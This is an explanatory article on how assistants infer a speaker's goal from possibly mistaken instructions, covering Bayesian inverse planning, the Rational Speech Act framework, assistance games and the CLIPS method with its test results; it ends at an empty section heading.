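# Inferring a speaker's goal from language and planning when instructions may be mistaken

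## What makes an instruction mistaken?

Goal inference from language means working out what a person wants from what they say. In artificial intelligence, it concerns assistants, which are software agents and robots that act on requests made in ordinary words. An assistant can carry out a request as a complete order, or it can treat the request as evidence of the speaker's goal and act to achieve that goal. Much of the research on the second approach uses inverse planning, which infers a goal by finding one that would make the observed behaviour a sensible plan. This method usually assumes that speakers have the facts right, but they are often mistaken.

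In a simple example, a gold coin is in a room with a red lock and a silver coin is in a room with a blue lock. Each key opens the lock of its own colour. The speaker wants the gold coin but has mixed up the two locks, and so tells the assistant, "Bring me the blue key." The assistant can see which lock is on which door and can reach both keys, but it cannot see which coin the speaker wants or what the speaker believes. If it brings the blue key, the speaker will open the blue lock and find the silver coin. This example simplifies a grid puzzle called Doors, Keys & Gems. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) uses that puzzle to test an assistant that infers goals from actions and instructions together.

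An instruction is mistaken when it would serve the speaker's goal if the speaker's beliefs were true, but doesn't serve it in fact. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, a benchmark for such cases, call the underlying condition a belief-reality mismatch. The speaker sees part of a situation, forms a false belief about the rest, and bases the instruction on that belief. In their example, a programmer gets an error message about a missing module, concludes that a software package is missing, and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so the error will come back even if the assistant reinstalls the package as asked.

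### Four defects

An instruction can also be ambiguous, which calls for a different remedy. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzles, for example, a speaker asks for a red key when three red keys are available. Listeners often resolve the ambiguity by considering why the speaker spoke at all. *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games* gives the example of a dinner guest who says "Pass the fish" when there are two fish dishes on the table. The guest presumably means the dish nearer the listener, because the guest could reach the other one without help.

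An incomplete instruction leaves out something the goal requires. In another of the puzzles, the speaker asks for one red key, but reaching the gem takes two. In office work, the missing part is more often a requirement that comes up late. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026), which looks at coding assistants, labels a first request incomplete if important requirements about scope, implementation, verification or delivery appear only in later turns.

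A slip of the tongue replaces the word the speaker meant with a wrong one. Suppose the speaker knows that the red lock guards the gold and intends to ask for the red key, but says "blue". A speaker who has the locks reversed, and so believes the blue one guards the gold, would say the same thing. The assistant can tell the two cases apart by asking, "You mean the blue key?", because only the speaker with the false belief would say yes.

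That "yes" is what makes a mistaken instruction hard to catch. Call an instruction clear if a competent listener recovers from it the request the speaker meant to make, feasible if the assistant can carry that request out, and wrong if carrying it out does not serve the goal. Ambiguous instructions fail on clarity. So do slips, because the listener recovers a request the speaker never intended. An incomplete instruction falls short without pointing the wrong way: one red key is a real step towards a gem that needs two. A false belief does its damage earlier, when the speaker works out what to ask for, and everything after that point can go perfectly. (A blunder in planning can do the same to a speaker with true beliefs. The models below treat blunders as noise.)

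The usual categories of failed communication tend not to cover mistaken instructions. In *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, Abbaschian (2026) counts something as a misunderstanding only when the listener takes away a materially different meaning from the one the speaker intended. An assistant that fetches the blue key has understood the speaker's meaning exactly, so by this definition no misunderstanding has occurred.

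Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, start instead from the philosopher Paul Grice's view that cooperative speakers are informative, truthful, relevant and clear. Breaking these four maxims produces incomplete, invalid, irrelevant and ambiguous instructions respectively. Saad and colleagues call an instruction invalid if it contains false information about actions that the task does not allow. They leave invalid instructions out of their tests because they think these would turn the task towards detecting deception or sarcasm. The blue-key request is honest, relevant, achievable and presumably clear, but the scheme has no category for an honest mistake about something the assistant can do.

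Infeasible requests are easier to detect because trying to carry them out exposes the problem. *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that use software tools, includes tasks in which the requested item is deliberately unavailable. The assistant has to notice this, tell the user and ask for an alternative. It meets no such obstacle with the blue key, which it finds and delivers.

### What the speaker can be wrong about

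The speaker in the coin example and the programmer with the missing module are both wrong about the current state of the world.

A speaker can also be wrong about how actions work. Suppose the speaker knows where each coin is but believes that blue keys open red locks. The speaker would make the request in the same words, but saying "the gold is behind the red lock" wouldn't help, because the speaker already knows that. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, study such errors in people who control a moving vehicle. For instance, people tend to underestimate inertia and so skid on icy roads. Their central observation is that actions that look poor in the real world may be close to the best available under the person's own beliefs about how the world responds. A method that assumes the person understands the real rules will then learn the wrong goal.

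The third kind of error is a mistaken belief about what the assistant can do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the speaker as someone who plans for both parties and then tells the assistant part of its share of the plan, so a mistaken belief about the assistant's abilities affects the plan before the speaker says anything. If the speaker thinks the assistant can only carry keys, but it could also open the red door and fetch the coin itself, the speaker will ask for a key. That request still helps, but less than asking for the coin would have. Speakers tend to discover an overestimate when the assistant fails, but an underestimate can last indefinitely because they never ask for what they think the assistant can't do.

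### The tools

Four ideas recur in attempts to infer goals from language. The most basic is Bayes' rule, which says how to revise probabilities in the light of evidence. For a goal g and an utterance u:

P(g | u) = P(u | g) × P(g) / P(u)

P(g) is the prior, the probability the assistant gives to the goal before anyone speaks. P(u | g) is the utterance model, the assumed probability that a speaker with that goal would say those words. The result, P(g | u), is the posterior. In the dinner example, if the guest is equally likely to want either dish, and would ask nine times in ten when wanting the distant one but only one time in ten when wanting the near one, then the posterior for the distant dish after the guest asks is 90%. This result depends largely on where the figures for P(u | g) come from.

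The standard source is a model of noisily rational choice, or Boltzmann choice. It assumes that people usually pick the better option, and that they pick it more reliably the larger its advantage. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, write the probability that a person whose goals assign reward r chooses option c from a set of options as:

P(c | r) = exp(β × r(c)) / Σ exp(β × r(c′))

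The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The rationality parameter β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. With two options whose rewards differ by 1, the person picks the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the description that assumes the least about someone who gets, on average, within a fixed distance of the best available reward. They apply it to many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrating a task, switching a robot off and using language. A sentence has no reward of its own, so they score it by the average reward of the robot behaviours that fit it.

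*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the model as the standard account of human choice in learning from people's preferences, usually with one fixed β for all the feedback. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) finds that setting β too high is especially harmful to the inferred reward, and that a β learned from data can account fairly well for many systematic human biases. It is less clear that learning β helps with a false belief, because noise scatters choices around the best option, while a speaker who has the locks reversed would ask for the blue key every time. Lowering β makes the assistant less sure of what the speaker wants, but gives it no particular reason to consider the red key.

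The Rational Speech Act framework applies the same reasoning to conversation. It builds up in three steps, here with m for a meaning the speaker may want to convey:

Literal listener: L₀(m | u) ∝ [1 if u is true of m, otherwise 0] × P(m)

Speaker: S₁(u | m) ∝ exp(β × (ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)))

Pragmatic listener: L₁(m | u) ∝ S₁(u | m) × P(m)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to". The literal listener knows only what the words conventionally mean. The speaker picks words that would lead such a listener to the right meaning at little cost, and the pragmatic listener infers the meaning from the speaker's choice. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, illustrates this with the sentence "Alex ate some of the cookies". There are four cookies, and Alex is initially equally likely to have eaten any number from none to four. "Some" is literally true of one, two, three or four, so the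 literal listener gives each a probability of 25%. A speaker who knows that Alex ate all four could say "all", which would leave the literal listener certain. With β = 1 and no costs, that speaker says "all" 80% of the time and "some" 20%. A speaker who knows that Alex ate one, two or three can only say "some". The pragmatic listener therefore takes "some" to mean "probably not all", giving about 31% to each of one, two and three and only 6% to four.

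The step to "not all" depends on the speaker having seen the whole plate. Degen calls this premise of the traditional argument the competence assumption, meaning that the speaker is well informed. Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2025) write in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* that, in the basic framework, the speaker will also always say things that are literally true. That requirement does not exclude the blue-key request, which rests on a false belief but, as an instruction, is neither true nor false itself.

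Human listeners adjust to who is talking. Mayn and colleagues asked adults to interpret ambiguous messages that supposedly came from either another adult or a four-year-old, and the participants looked for an implied meaning more often when they believed the sender was an adult. But this adjustment concerns how well the speaker reasons, and a speaker can reason flawlessly from a false belief. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) warn that if a pragmatic listener's model of the speaker is wrong, the listener's inferences will be wrong too.

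The last tool describes what the assistant is for. In an assistance game a human and an assistant act in a shared environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a quantity θ that only the human knows. θ stands for the human's goal. Both try to maximise the expected total:

E[ Σ γᵗ⁻¹ × R(sₜ, hₜ, aₜ; θ) ]

Here sₜ is the state of the world at step t, hₜ and aₜ are the actions of the human and the assistant, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues proposed this form of the game in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They wanted a robot to learn from its owner's morning habits to fetch coffee for the owner, rather than to want coffee itself. The game is relevant to mistaken instructions because obedience itself brings no reward. Delivering the blue key brings a reward only if it helps with whatever θ is.

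An assistant still has to infer θ from what the human does and says, which requires a model of the human. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) name the need for an accurate model as a main obstacle to using assistance games in complex settings. The original game also leaves out false beliefs. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' definition, both players observe the current state at every step, and θ is the only thing the human knows that the robot does not. The definition contains one set of states, one rule for how actions change them and one list of actions the robot can take, with no separate, possibly faulty version of any of these for the human.

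### An unusual goal or a false belief

Once an assistant allows for faulty beliefs, it must choose between explanations of a request. A speaker who asks for the blue key may want the silver coin and know where it is, or may want the gold coin and have mixed up the locks. The request is equally sensible in both cases, so the assistant can no longer use P(u | g) to tell them apart and can rely only on prior probabilities or evidence from outside the sentence.

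Actions raise the same problem. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (2020) includes two scenes in which a person reaches for a box. In the first, the person has a false belief about the boxes, so a helper should hand over the other box. In the second, the person has watched everything that happened and is reaching for the box to throw it away. A helper who looks only at the reach cannot tell which response is right.

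Most methods rule out one of the explanations in advance. Ruan and colleagues observe that research on unclear requests often treats the user as a reliable source of information about the task. If we assume that the speaker plans and talks from a true picture of the world (the accurate-speaker assumption), the blue key can only indicate that the goal is the silver coin. Dropping the assumption altogether is no better, because an assistant that can attribute any belief to the speaker can reconcile any instruction with any goal. Reddy and colleagues faced a similar problem. If they watched a person do a single task, they could explain every action by supposing the person believed that it led straight to the target. They avoided this by observing people on several tasks with known goals, and by assuming that people's beliefs stay fairly close to the truth.

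An observer who sees enough of a person's behaviour can distinguish their beliefs from their goals. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of every combination of goal and initial belief as a person moves about. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes a well-known experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a hungry student cannot see which food truck has parked behind a wall. The student may walk round to look before choosing where to eat. From the path alone, a model inferred both what the student believed and which food the student preferred, and its inferences closely matched those of human observers. A path with a detour provides much more evidence than the five words the assistant has from the speaker who wants the gold coin.

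## How does an assistant infer a goal from an instruction and a model of planning?

A speaker who asks for a key is usually also moving around, and an assistant can infer the speaker's goal from both the words and the movements. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method for this, cooperative language-guided inverse plan search (CLIPS), uses a model of how instructions arise. In the model, a speaker has a goal, makes a plan with actions for both the speaker and the assistant, starts to follow it, and sometimes tells the assistant part of it. For each possible goal, the assistant uses this model to calculate how probable the observed actions and words would be. It then takes the action that should require the least effort on average, weighting each goal by its probability.

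CLIPS builds on two earlier methods. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced sequential inverse plan search, which infers a goal from actions alone and updates the inference after each new action. *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) added instructions and infers the goal from both, from the viewpoint of an onlooker who watches a speaker and an assistant work together. In CLIPS, the assistant makes this inference itself, which changes the mathematics in one important way because some of the actions it observes are now its own.

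### A plan for two

The modelled speaker plans as though one mind controlled both the speaker and the assistant. If the goal is the silver coin, the plan is for the assistant to pick up the blue key and hand it over, and for the speaker to open the blue lock and take the coin. A more realistic speaker might also consider how the assistant will interpret the request, knowing that the assistant is considering why the speaker made it, and so on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave out this regress. Solving an assistance game exactly is intractable in general, and exact solutions may also assume that people are better strategists than they are.

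The idea of a single mind comes from research on human cooperation. *Modeling Communication to Coordinate Perspectives in Cooperation* (2021) describes an "Imagined We", a central agent with joint beliefs, desires and intentions that directs the partners as if they were its limbs. Each partner imagines this agent separately, and they coordinate smoothly when their versions match. Ying and colleagues admit that using the idea to explain speech is somewhat odd, since partners who already share a plan have no need to talk about it. They defend it as an approximation that saves a great deal of computation, and they also think it describes well how a helper infers what "we" must want from what we have said and done so far.

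As in the assistance game, s is the state of the world, h an action by the speaker and a an action by the assistant. For each goal g, the program estimates Q(s, h, a; g), the total cost of reaching g if the two take those actions now and then continue as cheaply as they can. The joint plan π gives every pair of actions a probability:

π(h, a | s) = exp(−β × Q(s, h, a; g)) / Σ exp(−β × Q(s, h′, a′; g))

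The sum runs over every pair of actions h′ and a′ available in state s. This is the Boltzmann choice rule again, with a minus sign because Q is a cost and lower is better. Strictly speaking, π is a policy, so it covers every state the two agents might reach and still applies if something unexpected happens on the way.

Suppose it is the assistant's turn and it can step towards a key or away from it. A step away adds two moves, one out and one back. The plan gives the step towards the key a probability of 88% at β = 1 and 56% at β = 1/8. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' assistant does not know β in advance, so it considers 33 values between 1/8 and 32 and revises their probabilities as it watches the speaker move. If the speaker wanders, lower values become more probable, and each later move has less effect on the assistant's inference about the goal.

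The assistant is also unsure how the speaker counts effort. In the grid puzzle, it considers four possibilities and treats them as equally likely at the start. In two of them, most of the speaker's actions take twice as much effort as the assistant's, and in two, unlocking a door takes the assistant a lot of effort. If the speaker asks for a key that is closer to the speaker than to the assistant, the assistant can then conclude that the speaker would rather not walk, when the request would otherwise look like bad planning.

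Two simplifications keep the planning manageable. The speaker and the assistant take turns, which reduces the number of options at each step without ruling out the best plan. The program also searches outwards from the current state instead of computing Q for every possible state. It examines up to 262,144 states from each neighbouring state and reuses the results at later steps.

### From a plan to a sentence

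CLIPS derives the values of the utterance model P(u | g) from the plan, whereas the previous chapter's dinner example assumed them. At each step, the modelled speaker talks with a fixed probability. If the speaker talks, the program first rolls out the plan by running it forward for a limited number of steps and listing the actions. In a plan to get the silver coin, the assistant might walk to the blue key, pick it up, walk back and hand it over, and the speaker might then walk to the blue lock, open it and take the coin.

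Nobody would say all of that, so the program keeps only the salient actions, the ones worth mentioning. In the grid puzzle these are picking up an item, handing it over and unlocking a door. The program also keeps the colours of the objects involved. The researchers drew up this list by hand. They suggest that a future version could learn it, for example by finding which actions best distinguish one plan from another.

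The program next picks a random subset of up to three salient actions to form a command, which is a formal expression such as "handover, from you to me, of a key, where the key is blue". This command describes the key by its colour, so it fits any blue key in the maze. An instruction in the model can therefore be ambiguous even though the plan behind it involves one definite key. The program leaves out some commands that people are less likely to give, including those in which the speaker would perform every action.

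A language model handles the last step, from command to words. Its prompt contains 18 examples of commands with matching sentences, such as the command above followed by "Hand me the blue key." Given a new command, it gives the probability of the speaker's exact words. It does not interpret the instruction or choose what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used *curie*, a version of GPT-3 that had no further training on instructions or human preferences, because such training can make a model assign too much probability to a few phrasings. They used a language model because it can score sentences that no researcher wrote down in advance.

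The same words can come from different commands, so the program adds up the possibilities:

P(u | s, π) = Σ P(u | c) × P(c | s, π)

The sum runs over commands c. P(c | s, π) is the probability that a speaker with plan π would pick command c in state s, and P(u | c) is the language model's score for the words u given that command.

The assistant can handle incomplete instructions because the model assumes that the speaker mentions a random subset of the salient actions. Suppose one goal requires only a red key and another requires a red and a blue one, and the speaker says, "Pass me the red key." A speaker with the simpler goal could mention only the red key, while a speaker who needs both could mention red, blue or both. If those three options are equally likely, the words are three times as probable under the simpler goal. With equal priors, that goal gets a posterior of 75% and the other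 gets 25%. Ying and colleagues had noted that real speakers sometimes leave things out, but in their earlier model the speaker always mentioned every salient action, so the same words would have all but eliminated the goal that needs both keys.

A speaker in the Rational Speech Act framework compares how different requests would affect the listener. A speaker who needed both keys would see that asking for only the red one would lead the listener to infer the wrong goal, and would usually ask for both. The speaker in CLIPS does not make this comparison, so the assistant draws weaker conclusions from what the speaker leaves out.

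### From the sentence back to the goal

The assistant now has a probability for the speaker's words and another for the speaker's movements, under every goal. It combines them with Bayes' rule:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) × Π [ P(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, hₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁) × P(uₜ, dₜ | sₜ, π) × P(hₜ | sₜ, π) ]

Π multiplies the bracketed terms together for every step t so far. P(g, π) is the prior probability of a goal g and its plan π. The first bracketed term is the probability of the new state, given the previous state and what both parties just did. The second is the probability of the speaker's choice to talk or not (dₜ) and of what they said (uₜ), and the third is the probability of the speaker's action.

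The first term is the same for every goal, because whether a key opens a door does not depend on what anyone wants, so it cancels out when the assistant rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The probability of deciding to talk is fixed, so it cancels out too. An assistant using CLIPS therefore learns nothing from silence, but the onlooker in Ying and colleagues' model could. In that model, the speaker talks with probability 0.95 if the plan contains something worth mentioning and 0.05 if it does not, so a silent speaker probably does not need help.

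In practice the assistant keeps a running weight for each possibility and updates it at every step:

new weight = old weight × P(uₜ | sₜ, π) × P(hₜ | sₜ, π)

The assistant then divides all the weights by their total. The grid puzzle has only four gems and four cost schemes, so the assistant can check every combination, and the result is exact for the model. It could not do this with a very large set of goals and would have to use samples. Zhi-Xuan reports in *Scaling Cooperative Intelligence via Inverse Planning and Probabilistic Programming* (2025) that sequential inverse plan search, which uses samples, scales to hundreds of possible goals.

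In the example with the two coins, let each coin have a prior of 0.5. A plan for silver needs the blue key, and a plan for gold needs the red one. Suppose that a speaker who wants silver says "Bring me the blue key" with probability 0.95, and one who wants gold says it with probability 0.05. The small figure allows for slips of the tongue and for blunders in planning. Then:

P(silver | "blue key") = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

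The assistant is 95% sure that the speaker wants the silver coin. This is the right conclusion to draw if the speaker's beliefs about the room are correct.

The speaker's movements can strengthen or overturn this inference. Suppose the speaker starts walking towards the red lock while waiting for the key. For someone who wants silver, each step that way wastes two moves compared with a step towards the blue lock. At β = 1, each step is therefore about 7.4 times as probable if the speaker wants gold as it is if they want silver. One step lowers the probability of silver from 95% to 72%, and a second lowers it to 26%. Two steps towards the blue lock would have raised it above 99.9%.

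### The assistant's own actions

The assistant updates its estimate of the speaker's goal using the speaker's actions but not its own. An onlooker should use both. If both parties follow the speaker's plan, as Ying and colleagues assume, the assistant's walk to the blue key is evidence that the plan involves that key. But the assistant walks there because it has already inferred that the speaker probably wants the key, so treating its own walk as new evidence would count the same inference twice.

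The assistant can also be misled by its own inaction. Suppose we add a bronze coin that the speaker can reach without a key. The speaker has said nothing yet, so the assistant waits for three steps. Under a joint plan for gold or silver, the assistant should already be on its way to a key, so suppose each idle step has a probability of 0.1. Under a plan for bronze, it has nothing to do, so suppose the probability is 0.9. If the three goals start out equally likely and the assistant counts its own idleness as evidence, the probability of bronze rises from 33% to 99.7%. The assistant then concludes that the speaker needs no help and keeps waiting. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn of this kind of error and say that earlier work on cooperative inference was vulnerable to it.

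They avoid it with the do-operator, a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl that distinguishes setting a quantity from observing it. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the distinction with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. They imagine a model of an expert who always knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. An agent that does not know where the prize is then uses this model to choose for itself, and picks box 1 at random. If the agent treats its choice as if the expert had made it, the prize must be in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2. With θ for the box that holds the prize and a for the agent's choice:

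P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1) = 0.5

In the second line, do(a = 1) means that the agent chose without knowing θ, so the choice gives no evidence about where the prize is. Opening the box and finding a frog would still give evidence about the prize's location, because, according to Ortega and colleagues, an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions.

To correct CLIPS, the assistant multiplies by P(hₜ | sₜ, π), the probability of the speaker's action alone, instead of the onlooker's term P(hₜ, aₜ | sₜ, π), the probability of both parties' actions. The assistant's actions still matter indirectly, because they change the situation in which the speaker acts next. If the assistant holds out the blue key and the speaker walks past it towards the red lock, the assistant should take that as evidence against silver.

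Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also give a simpler justification. The joint plan π describes what the speaker expects the assistant to do. The assistant chooses its actions by a different rule, so it should not update its beliefs as if those actions came from π.

### Choosing how to help

That rule is to minimise the expected remaining cost. Having seen the speaker's latest action hₜ, the assistant picks the action a that makes this sum smallest:

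Σ P(g | evidence) × Q(sₜ, hₜ, a; g)

The sum runs over the goals and, in the full version, over cost schemes as well. Suppose the speaker will have the coin in 10 steps if the assistant fetches the right key first, and in 20 if it fetches the wrong one. If silver is the goal with 95% probability, fetching the blue key first takes an expected 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 20 = 10.5 steps, and fetching the red key first takes 19.5. The assistant brings the blue key, as the speaker asked, but only because that action has the lowest expected number of steps.

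The rule can choose a slower route to the most probable goal to keep another possible goal within reach. In one of the grid puzzles, the speaker asks the assistant to unlock a red door, and there are two. The assistant infers that the speaker probably wants the blue gem but may want the green one. Door 2 is the quickest way to the blue gem but would leave the green one out of reach, while Door 3 leads to both. The rule selects Door 3, which causes a small delay if the goal is the blue gem but avoids a failure if it is the green one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with an assistant that draws one goal at random from the posterior and follows the plan for that goal. That assistant unlocks Door 2 about 66% of the time.

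Minimising this sum is a shortcut. Once the model of the speaker is fixed, the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a problem in which an agent has to act while part of the situation, here the goal, is hidden. A full solution would account for how each action affects both the world and what the assistant will know later. That usually takes too much computation, so CLIPS uses an approximation known as Q-MDP.

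The Q-MDP approximation dates from 1995. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) defines it as calculating how good each action would be if nothing were hidden, then averaging the results using the current probabilities. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes it as assuming that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. CLIPS builds this assumption into Q(s, h, a; g), the cost of reaching g when both parties pursue g from the next step onwards. The assistant could do this only if it knew by then that g was the goal, so Q-MDP tends to underestimate the remaining cost.

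The optimism matters most when the assistant has little idea what the speaker wants. Suppose gold and silver are equally likely. Each key then has an expected total of 15 steps. Pausing for one step first gives a total of 1 + 10 = 11, because the calculation treats the right key as known after the pause. So the assistant pauses, and if the speaker is also standing still, nothing has changed at the next step and the assistant pauses again.

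Now suppose the assistant could ask, "Which coin do you want?", and that this also takes one step. The rule would put the cost of asking at 11 as well, so it wouldn't favor a question over a pause. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* makes the stronger claim that information-gathering actions always come out as suboptimal. That is true for any single goal, since there is nothing to find out if the goal is known. When the costs are averaged over several goals, a question can rank above other actions, as it does here, but the rule doesn't count the value of the answer.

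Assuming that the uncertainty will clear up does little harm when the speaker keeps moving towards a goal, because the speaker's actions reveal it without any effort from the assistant. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026), robots instead choose actions that lead people to show what they want. These robots infer goals from actions alone, but the paper proposes that future ones could use language to set the initial probabilities of the goals, then infer from the person's actions how they plan to achieve their goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest that later versions of CLIPS should plan for what they might learn and ask questions when a request is unclear.

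### The state the speaker plans from

The 95% for silver depends on the accurate-speaker assumption, which enters the model in a single step. Before scoring any words or actions, the program computes the speaker's plan for each goal from sₜ, the actual state of the world, which is also the state the assistant observes. In the coin example, the room with the gold has a red lock in sₜ, so a plan for gold needs the red key. That is why a speaker who wants gold has only a 0.05 probability of asking for the blue key.

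To represent a speaker who has mixed up the locks, the assistant would need a second state, s′, in which the locks are swapped. It would compute the speaker's plan from s′ and still use sₜ to predict what happens when someone turns a key. In s′, getting the gold requires the blue key, so a speaker who wants gold would ask for the blue key with probability 0.95. CLIPS has no variable for s′. It allows for erratic speakers and for speakers who would rather not walk, but neither allowance represents a mistaken belief about the locks.

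Sequential inverse plan search better accommodates another kind of mistake, errors in planning. It models people who look only a limited distance ahead, and it can recognise a goal even when the plan fails. In one example, a person who can see the whole maze uses up a key on a door that leads closer to a gem, without realising that two other keys are needed to reach the gem. The method also allows for noise in what the observer sees, but it assumes that the person plans from the true state.

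Its designers do mention that replanning handles some errors in a person's model of the world, because people make a new plan when something unexpected happens. Replanning would help the speaker in the coin example only after the blue lock had opened to reveal the wrong coin. The speaker asks for the key before then, when nothing unexpected has happened yet.

The assumption holds in the grid puzzles used to test CLIPS because the rules let both players see the whole map at all times. A speaker therefore has no reason to be wrong about which lock is on which door.

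## How well did this method work when it was tested?

The CLIPS experiments test how well the method handles vague and incomplete requests from people who have the facts right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 55 problems, 30 in the grid puzzle and 25 in VirtualHome, a simulator of household chores. In each problem, the assistant sees what the speaker has done so far, receives an instruction, and has to work out the speaker's goal and help achieve it.

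### The problems

In the grid puzzle, the goal is always one of four coloured gems. The household problems have three settings, with 6 possible goals for preparing food, 12 for setting a table and 12 for serving drinks. In one household problem, the speaker puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The speaker doesn't say how many to bring, and the plates alone don't show that the speaker wants cutlery. Together, the request and the plates suggest three forks and three knives.

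The speaker gives only one instruction in each grid problem because the researchers thought more would make the goal too easy to guess. Ten of the household problems have more than one instruction.

A program plays the speaker. It follows a joint plan prepared in advance and makes a new one if that plan stops working. If the assistant's behaviour becomes ten times as likely to be random as to be helpful, the program stops relying on the assistant and plans alone. In the main tests, the assistant stops revising its estimate of the goal after receiving the instruction, so that it has the same evidence as the human raters.

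Those raters were 100 adults in the United States, who each judged 15 grid problems, giving 50 judgments per problem. For each problem, they watched an animation that ended with the instruction, ticked every gem they thought the speaker might want, and then ticked the keys the assistant should fetch or the doors it should unlock. They earned a bonus for accuracy, which was larger if they ticked the right gem and few others. The household problems had no human raters.

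### The alternatives

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with other methods, including two versions of CLIPS that use only part of the evidence. One infers the goal from the speaker's actions alone and the other from the instruction alone.

Two more are literal followers. They use a language model to work out which command the words express, without considering the speaker's movements or goal. Asked for a red key, the naive version fetches any red key at random, while the efficient version fetches whichever one takes the least effort. After carrying out the command, both stop helping and leave the speaker to finish alone. This is a harsh version of literal obedience, since a real speaker who needed more help could ask again. (The two versions behave identically in the household problems, where there is nothing to choose between objects of the same kind.)

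The last alternative is GPT-4V, a 2023 model from OpenAI that accepts images. It received the rules, the final frame of the animation and the instruction, with no worked examples.

### Results

The table gives averages for the grid puzzle. Precision is the share of the assistant's chosen keys and doors that were right, and recall is the share of the right ones that it chose. An assistant that fetches one of two necessary keys and nothing else has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A plan length of 1.26 means that reaching the gem took 26% more steps than with CLIPS. The last column gives the correlation with the raters' average judgments about how to help, where 1 is perfect agreement.

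| Method | Probability of true goal | Precision | Recall | Plan length | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 1.26 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 1.68 | 0.45 |
| Literal, efficient | – | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.55 | 0.47 |
| Literal, naive | – | 0.58 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 0.54 |
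| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | 0.11 |

With four gems, a blind guess would give the true goal a probability of 0.25. The speaker's actions alone barely improve on that, because the speaker usually hasn't gone far before speaking. Most of the improvement comes from the instruction, but the actions add a good deal once the assistant has heard it. CLIPS could not have reached 1.00, because some problems don't contain enough evidence to identify the goal. Its lead over people on this measure is modest, given that there were 30 problems and the standard errors were 0.05 for CLIPS and 0.04 for people. CLIPS has a clearer lead over people in choosing how to help.

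In the household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 with the instruction only and 0.25 with actions only. A blind guess would score between 0.08 and 0.17. CLIPS fetched everything it should have (a recall of 1.00), with a precision of 0.87, compared with 0.59 to 0.64 for the other methods. Their plans were also 30% to 48% longer.

CLIPS does better at helping than at identifying the goal because one action can serve several goals. In one grid problem, the speaker asks for a yellow key while walking to pick up a red one. Any of the three gems on the left could be the goal, and neither people nor CLIPS can identify which one. CLIPS fetches the yellow key on the left, which is the right key for all three gems.

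In the puzzle where the speaker asks for one red key but needs two, CLIPS infers that the goal is the red gem and fetches both keys, which fulfils the request and goes beyond it. The literal followers bring only one key.

The rule for choosing actions also matters. In the household problems, precision fell from 0.87 to 0.59 when the assistant instead followed the plan for one randomly drawn goal, even though its inferences about the goal were the same.

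### Agreement with people

CLIPS's judgments about the goal also had a correlation of 0.93 with the participants' average judgments. A typical participant's answers had a correlation of 0.85 with that average, so CLIPS matched it better than most participants did.

A year earlier, Ying and colleagues had found similar agreement from an onlooker's point of view. They made 20 animations of a speaker and an assistant working in the grid puzzle and showed them to 120 people, half of whom also saw the instruction. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. Ying and colleagues chose the model's noise level partly to maximise this agreement, although a wide range of levels gave a good fit.

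In their study, the instruction was also most useful early on. Before anyone had moved, the model gave the true goal a probability of 0.64 with the instruction and 0.25 without it. By the last judgment, the probabilities were 0.99 and 0.98. Someone who can wait will learn the goal from actions alone, but a helper often needs to know it sooner.

### Watching for longer

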